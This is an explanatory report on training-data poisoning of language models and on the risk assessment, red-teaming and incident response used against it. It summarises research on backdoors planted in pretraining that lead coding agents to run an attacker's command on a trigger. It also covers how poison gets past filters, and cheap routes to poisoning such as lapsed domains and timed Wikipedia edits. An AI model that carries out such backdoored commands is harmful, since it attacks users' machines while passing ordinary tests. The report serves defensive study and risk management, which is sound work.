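# Risk assessment, red-teaming and incident response against training-data poisoning

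## How training data is poisoned, and what controls and processes exist against it

Training-data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning model learns from, to change how the model behaves. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a system that wrote signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that kept learning from its conversations, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and coding agents, give attackers more opportunities because they learn from far more text than anyone could read.

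Developers defend against poisoning with technical controls and governance processes. Technical controls are measures built into the training pipeline, such as a filter that removes suspect text. Governance processes are the routines people use to decide what to protect (risk assessment), look for failures (red-teaming) and act on them (incident response).

### What poisoning does to a model

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that researchers use "poisoning" for two different attacks. In data poisoning, the attacker alters only the data, and the victim trains a model on it with their own methods. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the training procedure and hands over a finished model. A victim of data poisoning can inspect the data, but someone who downloads a poisoned model may have only its weights,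 the billions of numbers set during training.

The damage also varies in kind and in how likely anyone is to notice it. Degraded performance, where the model gets worse at everything, is the crudest result, and NIST notes that ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal it. A general bias is subtler, with the model favouring one brand or claim whenever the subject comes up. This happens for every user, so a tester who asks about that subject can observe it.

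A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that otherwise acts normally. It appears only in response to a trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or a situation. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance, so typical evaluations can miss the backdoor, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

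Much bad training data is accidental. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes active poisoning from passive contamination, the errors and junk that any large crawl collects. The same filter may remove some of both, but a poisoner will study the filter and write data to evade it.

### From a web comment to a deployed agent

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely it is that a comment an attacker posts under an article on someone else's website will end up in a training set. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in several open training sets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming live sites, they replaced the real comments with test text in saved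 copies of those pages. After software extracted the plain text from each page, 71.9% of the planted comments remained.

Filtering did more. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a classifier that scores writing quality passed 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters let through about 5.5%. Multiplying the three stages gives the chance that a comment aimed at a random page reaches the training set:

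0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

That is not negligible compared with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training set whose filters Graf and colleagues used. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final set, the number that sufficed in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

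The filters score whole documents, so a short comment under a decent article gets through on the article's score. Pages with the planted text passed about as often as pages with their original comments (5.5% against 7.2%, a difference Graf and colleagues did not find significant). The estimate may well be too high, since a page whose code shows a comment box may still have spam protection or a moderator. It is also based on one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

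Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed poisoned data from pretraining through to finished agents. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They pretrained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which poisoned documents made up at most 0.1%. Post-training, which shapes a model into an assistant or agent, was clean at every stage. It consisted of worked examples of instructions and tool use, training on preferences for safer answers, and practice on command-line tasks. The finished agents turned requests into computer commands.

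The backdoor survived. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking type of file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters placed in an unrelated task. On matching tasks without the trigger, poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either, since after pretraining the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and their unpoisoned counterpart 58.3%.

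The first stage of post-training made the backdoor more effective, even though that stage used clean data. The attack seldom worked straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversational format in which requests arrive. The model then learned this format, and the attack's success rate at the largest model size rose to 92.0%.

The result counts an attack as successful if it works once in 32 tries, which favors the attacker, although an attacker may need only one success. An outsider would also have to place a great deal of text to reach 0.1% of a corpus. A campaign of short comments would probably fall well below that, since each comment is only a small part of its page. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, the rare-string backdoor still fired, but on 1.4% of prompts and in a single training run.

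A bias seems to be less durable. Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival. With this text again making up 0.1% of tokens, their largest model favoured that company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and post-training cut the gap to 2.6 points. Post-training removed more of the bias from larger models, whereas the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted grew stronger with model size. The two experiments differ too much for a firm comparison, but Hu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the backdoor persists because clean post-training teaches a model how to use its tools without correcting the planted association.

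### Other points of entry

Public web text gives attackers the widest access to training data, but they can also poison post-training data, where the datasets are smaller and each example has more influence. Companies often collect this data from crowdworkers and open-source communities. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that poison at this stage can alter a model's safety behaviour more precisely, because these examples teach the model what to refuse. Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that hostile recruits could infiltrate the contractors who supply such data, but add that how practical this would be is less well studied.

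Attackers can also poison a system through user feedback if it keeps learning after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the famous case. NIST also records attackers sending millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Guidance on AI data security from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), co-written with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies, therefore recommends that organisations guard user feedback as strictly as training data.

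Many organisations download a model and adapt it instead of pretraining their own, so they inherit whatever its maker or an intermediary put in it. NIST cites research in which backdoors in downloaded models remained after the new owner's fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task.

Insiders can also poison training data. An employee with write access to the data store can bypass a web filter by changing the data after the filter has run.

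### Poisoned training data and poisoned search results

Many chatbots search the web or a company's files while answering. The software pastes the passages it finds into the model's input, and the model writes its reply from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. A false page can mislead such a chatbot even if its training data was clean. The terms are easy to confuse because NIST lists "knowledge base poisoning" among the attacks on retrieval.

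The remedy depends on whether the false page reached the model through search or through its training data. If it came through search, the operator can drop the page from the index or stop trusting the site, and the next answer changes. If the model was trained on the page, deleting it has no effect, because what the model learned is already in its weights. A quick first test is to ask the question again with search switched off. If the false claim persists, that suggests it came from the training data, though the model may have made it up.

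### Technical controls and their gaps

Six controls recur in the official guidance and the research. Much of what follows about their limits comes from NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance by cyber-security agencies from eight countries.

- An integrity hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The downloader recomputes the code and rejects a mismatch. A match shows only that the data equals what the source published, so poison added before publication passes. For freshly crawled pages there is no original version to compare.
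- A provenance record logs where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a signed ledger that accepts additions but no edits, so that nobody can rewrite the history unseen. Such a ledger identifies a source without showing whether the source was honest, and an entry that stops at the website cannot tell an article from the comments beneath it.
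- Data filters remove suspect text before training. Hu and colleagues argue that they would need to catch nearly everything, because so little poison is enough, and that poison written as ordinary prose leaves them little to detect. Stricter settings have a price: they can also throw out minority dialects and specialised technical writing.
- Access restrictions limit who can change datasets, code and weights. They do nothing about text that arrived already poisoned, or about a person whose job includes the access.
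- Model scanners examine a finished model. Some search the file for malicious code; others look for traces of a learned backdoor. NIST reports that most backdoor defences target image classifiers with fixed triggers, and NCSC-NZ warns that the effectiveness of the security tools now on sale "can be hard to verify".
- Retraining means either further training on clean data or starting again. Further training is cheaper, often costs the model some performance, and failed to remove the backdoor in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Starting again works only if the developer has first found the poison, and it means paying for pretraining twice.

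Given these gaps, Hu and colleagues place more trust in checks applied when a model acts. Running an agent in a sealed environment, or requiring a person's approval before it runs a risky command, can limit the harm it does even if it has a backdoor. These checks suit agents better than chatbots, which may do harm only through what a user reads and believes.

### What the three processes should decide

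Google's *Controls*, a page of its Secure AI Framework, matches five technical measures to data poisoning: cleaning the data, keeping an inventory of it, restricting access, protecting integrity and using secure tools. The page applies red-teaming, incident response and risk governance to every risk and describes each in a single sentence, so a company that wants to use them against poisoning has to work out for itself what they should produce.

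Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be in order to decide what to do about it, so a score alone is not enough. For poisoning, the decisions are whether to use a given dataset or downloaded model, which controls to pay for, and what remaining risk a responsible manager accepts. NCSC-NZ leaves the choice among its measures to this kind of assessment.

Red-teaming is an organised effort by a system's defenders to make it fail before an attacker does. A red team might insert harmless marked text into its own company's data pipeline to see whether the filters catch it, or search a finished model for a backdoor. The company should use the findings to decide whether to release the model, delay it or send it back for repair, and to identify which control let the problem through.

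Incident response covers the planned steps for detecting a failure, recovering from it and learning from it. Responders have to decide under time pressure whether to halt a training run or withdraw a model, and which checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved earlier in training) is safe to return to.

All three can lead to the right decision without anything changing. Follow-through means that a finding leads to a fix with an owner, a deadline and a check that it worked.

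Processes and controls also fail without each other. If a filter flags a batch of a contractor's examples three weeks into a company's training run, somebody has to weigh the cost of stopping against the chance of a false alarm. In a related case, when a training database fails its certificate check, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's instruction is to abort the training and audit the whole database. That advice is sound only if the engineer on duty has the authority to follow it.

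If the engineer stops the run, the response team needs to know who supplied the batch, what else that supplier sent, and which checkpoints were saved after the model trained on it. A provenance record shows all of this. Without one, the company can either discard every contractor's work or resume training at the risk that poisoned data remains. NIST describes a technique called "poison forensics" that traces an attack back to the training examples responsible, but someone must first detect the attack in a deployed model, and the technique doesn't identify who wrote the examples.

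## Risk assessment: how the 250-document experiment changed the estimate

To decide how much to spend on protecting a web dataset, a developer has to estimate how hard it is to poison. Until late 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models learn from more text, so they would take more poisoned text to attack. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that this assumption did not hold for the backdoor they tested.

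### What the experiment measured

The team pretrained 72 models from scratch, at sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. The team trained some models of the two smaller sizes on half or twice the standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, because results can vary between training runs with identical settings.

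The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. According to Anthropic's summary, this behaviour can be measured straight after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that writes vulnerable code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training. The team had each model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of the continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was already visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the backdoor did not work at any size.

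The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents at each size, although the larger models had been trained on much more clean text by then. If the share of poisoned text determined whether the attack worked, the largest models should have been far harder to corrupt.

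The pattern also held in fine-tuning, with a more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The figure of 250 documents may not apply directly to commercial models. Developers now train models far larger than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend continues at larger sizes or for more harmful behaviours. None of the 72 models went through post-training, so nobody knows whether the gibberish backdoor would have reached a finished product. Further training on clean text might also weaken a backdoor. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the team planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German and worked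 almost every time. They then continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause.

### The number depends on the behaviour

Other experiments also find that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 examples for a fine-tuning backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests, across models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor that makes an agent issue hidden tool calls. No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, even when those examples were nearly half of the data, and the attack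 commonly succeeded only with about 1,000 or more.

The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, which makes an agent run an attacker's command, needs even more poisoned documents. With 250, the success rate was zero in all five pretraining runs. The results at larger doses do not fit a constant threshold well. With a rare string as the trigger, 50,000 documents produced the command on 20.8% of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but on 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The extra clean text seems to have diluted the poison, but these were single runs, and chance has a large effect. At the highest dose, three runs of the larger model that differed only in their random seed gave results from 3.8% to 20.0%.

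A risk assessor can therefore rely on the general finding that a bigger corpus gives weak protection, at least against simple backdoors. But the figure of 250 comes from tests of one behaviour in one range of model sizes.

### Why a count changes the risk register

A risk register is an organisation's list of the risks it faces, with a likelihood, an impact and a person responsible for each. When the poisoned data an attacker needed was estimated as a percentage of the corpus, a company could record web poisoning as "too diluted to matter" and close the entry. Earlier pretraining experiments had assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. At the document length Souly and colleagues used, that is about 155,000 documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens and about 60 million in a corpus of 100 trillion. An outsider would struggle to place 60 million documents unnoticed.

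If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, that number is 250 in both cases, assuming the threshold holds for a corpus hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment. A larger corpus may even help the attacker, since it draws on more websites where they could plant text. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the 2025 International AI Safety Report also cited the result as evidence against the idea that larger datasets dilute the risk.

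The experiment does not show that an attack is likely. Anthropic argues that getting any chosen text into a training set is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers have to commit to their poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. This advantage depends on the developer inspecting both and having some idea what to look for. A company that closed its risk-register entry on poisoning because it expected clean data to dilute the poison probably does neither.

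### What a filter is worth

Suppose a filter catches a share r of poisoned documents. The rest, 1 − r, get through, so an attacker who wants 250 in the training set has to submit

250 / (1 − r)

To get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, an attacker must submit 250 if there is no filter, 2,500 if a filter catches 90% of them, 25,000 if it catches 99% and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. The figures with a filter are averages, so an attacker who submits exactly 250,000 documents against the 99.9% filter would get slightly fewer than 250 through about half the time.

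Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make the same calculation in tokens. They assume a model with 5 trillion parameters, a corpus of 100 trillion tokens and poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each. Without a filter, the attacker needs about 287,000 tokens. With a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs 287 million, or 0.00029% of the corpus. Using the average length that Souly and colleagues give, 1,680 tokens, raises the total to 420 million, which is still a tiny part of the corpus. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough poison to compromise a model.

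That conclusion depends on a fixed threshold of 250, which is doubtful for the reasons above. If a behaviour takes 2,500 documents, the same filter forces the attacker to submit 2.5 million. The error could also run the other way, because the formula treats r as a property of the filter alone, as if the attacker did not adapt to it. The 0.13% chance that Graf and colleagues estimated for a comment on a random page amounts to an r of 99.87%, and most of that loss comes from pages with no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages that have one would need about 6,300 attempts for 250 successes, where random targeting takes some 190,000. (Even this flatters the attacker. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, far less than the documents in the 250-document experiment.)

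The value of r also varies with the poison. Graf and colleagues passed planted text through the kind of automatic rewriting that turns web pages into synthetic training data. The rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Gibberish poison has the best-known threshold and is also among the easiest to remove, so an assessor who combines that threshold with a filter's success against gibberish will learn little about subtler attacks. Banerjee and Aarne cite an extreme case from post-training, an attack called Phantom Transfer. Even a language model told exactly how the attack worked failed to pick out the poisoned examples, so r is close to zero for poison of this kind.

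A company can at least measure r by planting its own test samples, as Banerjee and Aarne also recommend, and it should count false alarms in the same test. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean text would flag 2.6 billion tokens in a corpus of 260 billion, or about 6,200 clean tokens for every poisoned one in the 250-document attack. Nobody can review that much text by hand, so the company either discards what was flagged or loosens the filter.

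### Whether later training removes the poison

If filtering lets some poison through, post-training might still remove it. Souly and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor, but they had not planted the backdoors during pretraining.

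The newer experiments by Graf and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues give conflicting results on the effect of model size. Both sets of figures below are for poison at 0.1% of training tokens. The brand-bias figures are percentage-point gaps between the poisoned model and a clean one. The backdoor figures are the share of prompts on which the attack, using the file-path trigger, worked at least once in 32 tries.

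| Planted behaviour | Parameters | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| Brand bias | 260 million | +19.6 points | +4.9 points |
| Brand bias | 1.3 billion | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |
| Command backdoor | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 13.1% |
| Command backdoor | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 51.9% |
| Command backdoor | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.7% |

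The 92.7% figure counts a success if any of 32 tries produces the command. Hu and colleagues also measured the rate per try, which was 50.9%. The rate per try can't be calculated from the headline figure alone because prompts differ. Some set off the backdoor on most tries and others almost never do, and 32 tries add little for either kind. If every try had the same independent chance p of producing the command, then 1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927 would give p ≈ 0.08, far below the measured rate. With the rare-string trigger, the same calculation gives 0.35% per try from a headline figure of 10.5%, but the measured rate was 1.8%. A register should include the rate per try as well as the headline figure, since the rate per try describes what happens to one request from one user.

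The amount of poison cannot explain why the two trends are opposite. Hu and colleagues trained every model size on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text, so at a constant poisoning rate of 0.1%, their largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest. But it kept less of the bias after post-training.

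The most obvious difference is that a backdoor has a trigger, which clean examples hardly ever contain, whereas ordinary training in helpful, balanced answers can push against a brand bias. This would explain why the backdoor survives, but not why it grows stronger with model size. To explain the growth, Hu and colleagues offer only the hypothesis that larger models are better at retaining rare associations.

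The form of the poison may matter too. Hu and colleagues got the 92.7% with documents that state the planted rule in ordinary prose, but only 3.2% with documents that imitate a chat transcript. Graf and colleagues used transcript-style poison for their main results, which may be the weaker form. But they also tried a version without chat labels, and after post-training their largest model retained none of that bias either. Hu and colleagues' prose poison was also much more varied, covering thousands of topics in 50 styles, whereas Graf and colleagues used 40 question-and-answer pairs for each pair of brands. Nobody has tested a trigger and a brand bias with the same text, models and post-training.

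The measurements are also rough. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to two competing answers, using 20 test items for each pair of brands, so the gaps that remain in the larger models may be partly noise. Cutting the poison a hundredfold only reduced the gap in the largest model from 2.6 points to 2.3. For the command backdoor, three runs at 1.7 billion parameters gave results ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%. The rise with size looks reliable across all of Hu and colleagues' settings at this dose, but a company that trained one model could get a result anywhere in a similarly wide range.

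Post-training gives some protection against a planted opinion but none against a planted command, so the two behaviours need separate entries in a risk assessment.

### A sample register entry

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide that many organisations could use to structure such an entry. Its chapter *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the practical steps under four functions. *Govern* covers responsibilities and policies, *map* covers what could go wrong in a given setting, *measure* covers testing and tracking, and *manage* covers the organisation's response. NIST is revising the framework.

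An imaginary company plans to pretrain a coding agent with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. Its entry for poisoning by an outsider might look like this.

| Function | Cell | Sample entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Owner | Head of training data; the chief technology officer signs for the remaining risk | Company decision |
| Map | Scenario | Planted web text gives the agent a backdoor, and it runs an attacker's command on a user's machine | Shown in experiments with up to 4 billion parameters |
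| Map | Impact | Severe if the agent can run commands without approval | The company's own knowledge of its users and the agent's permissions |
| Map | Likelihood of an attempt | Unknown | No usable rate |
| Measure | Likelihood that planted text gets in | 0.13% per comment on a random page, until the company has tested its own filters | One estimate, for one open set of filters |
| Measure | Likelihood that the backdoor survives | From about 1% to over 90% of prompts in 32 tries, depending on dose and trigger | A few runs on small models |
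| Manage | Treatment | Human approval for risky commands; monthly filter tests with planted samples | Experiments and judgement |
| Manage | Stopping rule | Pause training if more than 25 documents with the same unexplained instruction have passed the filters; resume only when the owner agrees in writing | Judgement |

The owner may be the most useful cell in the table, and the company can fill it in without any research. NIST asks organisations to document who is responsible for what, and it places responsibility for decisions about AI risk with executive leadership. The company also largely controls the impact, because it sets the agent's permissions.

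The stopping rule has to depend on what people find in the data. *SilentCall* suggests that an automatic halt triggered by odd behaviour in the training loss (the running measure of a model's errors) would miss the backdoor, since the loss did not predict which runs would acquire it. Hu and colleagues found that capability benchmarks would not help either. The limit of 25 is a tenth of the 250-document threshold, which leaves a margin for poison that nobody has spotted. The size of that margin is arbitrary, and the rule does not help if nobody recognises any of the poison.

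The risk estimate lacks a figure for the likelihood of an attempt. All the experiments start after someone has decided to attack, and the 0.13% is likewise a chance per attempt. Banerjee and Aarne come closest to providing a figure, but they describe the likelihood only in words. They consider states the most likely attackers, and insiders and terrorist organisations moderately likely. They think financially motivated criminals are unlikely to bother, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. They also describe one real case, in which a researcher affected the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code repositories. This case shows that attempts happen, but calculating a rate would also require the number of training runs in which an attack could have occurred. Even a complete list of known attacks would probably leave some out, since a backdoor that works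 as intended goes unnoticed.

The gap matters because the likelihoods multiply:

yearly risk = chance of an attempt × chance that enough poison gets in × chance that the backdoor survives × chance that the trigger comes up in use

Suppose the company estimates the last three factors together at between 1% and 10%, but can only narrow the yearly chance of an attempt to between 0.1% and 10%. The product is then between 0.001% and 1%, a thousandfold range.

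### Is the score worth having?

Many risk registers would reduce that range to a single number by rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying them. Poisoning might get a 2 for likelihood and a 5 for impact, for a score of 10. The objection is that this is false precision, since the 2 is based only on the fact that few people have heard of an attack. A frequent nuisance with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2 also scores 10, though any sensible manager would treat the two differently. Once the score is in a spreadsheet, people who never saw the reasoning will sort by it. NIST warns that risk measurements can be oversimplified or gamed, and that being unable to measure a risk does not make it either high or low.

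A company can rank its controls without knowing the chance of an attempt. If human approval would block 90% of the attacker's commands, and a better filter would halve the chance that enough poison gets in, then approval leaves a tenth of the original risk and the filter leaves half. This holds whether the yearly chance of an attempt is one in ten or one in a thousand, because that chance affects both results equally. The company needs only estimates of how well each control works, which it can get by testing.

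This works only for controls against the same attacker. A web filter doesn't stop insiders, so the choice between a better filter and tighter access restrictions depends on which kind of attack is more common. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance that encourages organisations to express technology risks in financial and other terms comparable with their other risks, so that executives can divide resources among them. For poisoning, that comparison requires knowing how often attacks happen, which nobody has measured. A score can help a company decide which control to buy first, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend in total.

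Another reason to keep the entry is that, if it has an owner, somebody has to choose a response to the risk. NIST lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as possible responses. Not every cell needs a number. NIST asks organisations to document the risks that they cannot measure, so "unknown" is a legitimate entry for the chance of an attempt, and more honest than a score of 2. An executive who accepts the risk then knows that the main likelihood is missing.

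The entry also needs a date for its next review. A company that closed its entry on poisoning in 2024, because it expected a large training set to dilute the poisoned documents, had a defensible reason until the 250-document result came out in October 2025. Someone then had to notice the result and reopen the entry. NIST recommends periodic reviews with assigned roles. The obvious times to review this entry are after a poisoning experiment on larger models, after a change to the company's filters, and whenever the company decides to let the agent run commands without approval.

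## Repairing public datasets: the 2023 poisoning disclosure and the LAION-5B withdrawal

A company that trains on a public dataset can list poisoning in its risk register, but it relies on the dataset's maintainer to repair the data. In February 2023, researchers reported that outsiders could cheaply poison ten popular datasets, and told the maintainers how to prevent it. That December, a researcher reported links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion images, and its maintainer withdrew the whole dataset.

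LAION-5B was contaminated through an ordinary web crawl, and there is no sign that anyone planted the links to change a model. The case is relevant here because it is a well-documented dataset recall, and a maintainer who found poisoned data in a public dataset would face many of the same problems.

### How a dataset can change after someone checks it

Large image datasets are usually lists of image web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on one downloads the images from the original websites. LAION, a non-profit that publishes such lists, says in *Questions, answered* that it discarded its own copies of the images after processing them. This saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems, but the images a developer downloads may not be the ones the maintainer checked.

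Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated what it would cost an attacker to exploit this gap. Web domains lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed domain controls what appears at its old addresses. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset, or COYO-700M, a similar list, for about $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is roughly 41,000 images.

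The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, so the team tested whether changing the images was enough. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) for each of 20 target pictures, then trained one image-recognition model on the result. In one attack, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to six of ten pictures. In the other, a filter for explicit content flagged nine of ten harmless pictures. The domains would have cost more than $60, but no more than $1,000 for each attack.

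The team also bought a few lapsed domains from each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. In CC3M, one of the older datasets, the only suspicious domain belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. The search of LAION-400M was less conclusive, because about 183 million of its images had changed and the team could look closely at only a few thousand domains.

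Text datasets have a related weakness. Developers who train on Wikipedia normally use the complete copies that it releases twice a month. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is live when the copying software reaches the page stays in that copy permanently. The copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker could make an edit just before the page is copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits, without making any of their own, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. They expect rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that.

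*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* proposes holding back each Wikipedia snapshot and applying moderators' corrections before releasing it. A one-day delay would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

### Six datasets published hashes, but few downloaders check them

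Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers of the image lists publish an integrity hash of every image. They contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets. Maintainers of six datasets then added hashes, and two datasets already had them.

| Datasets | Hashes of the images before the disclosure | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | None | Published |
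| FaceScrub, PubFig | Published | No change needed |
| COYO-700M | A looser kind that tolerates small changes | No change reported |
| VGG Face | None | No change reported |

The six datasets have only two maintainers. Four are LAION's, and the other two are from Google, where several members of the research team worked. The fix also did not become standard practice. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes when the team updated the paper.

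Publishing a hash protects users from poisoned images only if their download tool compares it with the file. The team examined the six most popular download scripts for each of FaceScrub and PubFig and found only one per dataset that could make this comparison. Most people download the larger datasets with a free tool called img2dataset, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests the team logged. The team added a verification option to the tool, but in October 2026 the documentation on PyPI's *img2dataset* page still listed it as off by default and suggested it for users who want "to be extra safe". Without that option, the tool saves a hash of whatever arrives but never compares it with the maintainer's, so the hash may help an investigator later but doesn't keep a poisoned image out.

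Developers have a good reason to leave verification off. Websites often resize, crop or re-encode their images, which changes the hash. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M files with the images online. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still available, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. If an attacker had controlled 0.01% of the original dataset, or 330 images, the check would have discarded about 5,500 harmless images for every poisoned one.

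A looser hash, such as the one COYO-700M uses, still matches an image after resizing, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches too. Another compromise would be to discard a changed image only if its domain has also changed owners. Carlini and colleagues used roughly this test to look for past attacks, and it flagged at most three of the CC3M domains with more than ten images, so a developer would lose very little data. However, the test would miss an attacker who breaks into a website without buying it, and someone would have to check the ownership of millions of domains for each new download.

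Developers have to weigh a guaranteed loss of data against protection from an attack that nobody has yet observed on these datasets. Those who can't estimate the chance of an attempt will probably keep the data.

### How LAION withdrew and cleaned its dataset

People had raised concerns about LAION's data well before December 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Google decided in 2022 not to release Imagen, an image generator trained partly on a LAION dataset, after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the data. The dataset remained in circulation after Google's decision.

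David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began examining LAION-5B in September 2023. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that an outside party had noticed suspicious material but had been unable to get anyone to act. The party's sample matched no known abuse images, but it prompted a wider search.

Thiel published the results on 20 December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The researchers looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) mostly by matching image fingerprints against databases of known material. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they viewed no abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's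 *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) puts the total at more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of them externally validated.

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December, the day before the report came out. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist and not from Stanford, which had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint seems fair. Carlini and colleagues told maintainers about a weakness that nobody was known to have exploited, whereas the links in LAION-5B led to illegal images that people could still open. LAION acted within a day of hearing about them, so it would probably have withdrawn the dataset sooner if Stanford had told it sooner. However, Stanford had reported the addresses to child-protection organisations, which can try to get the images removed at their source.

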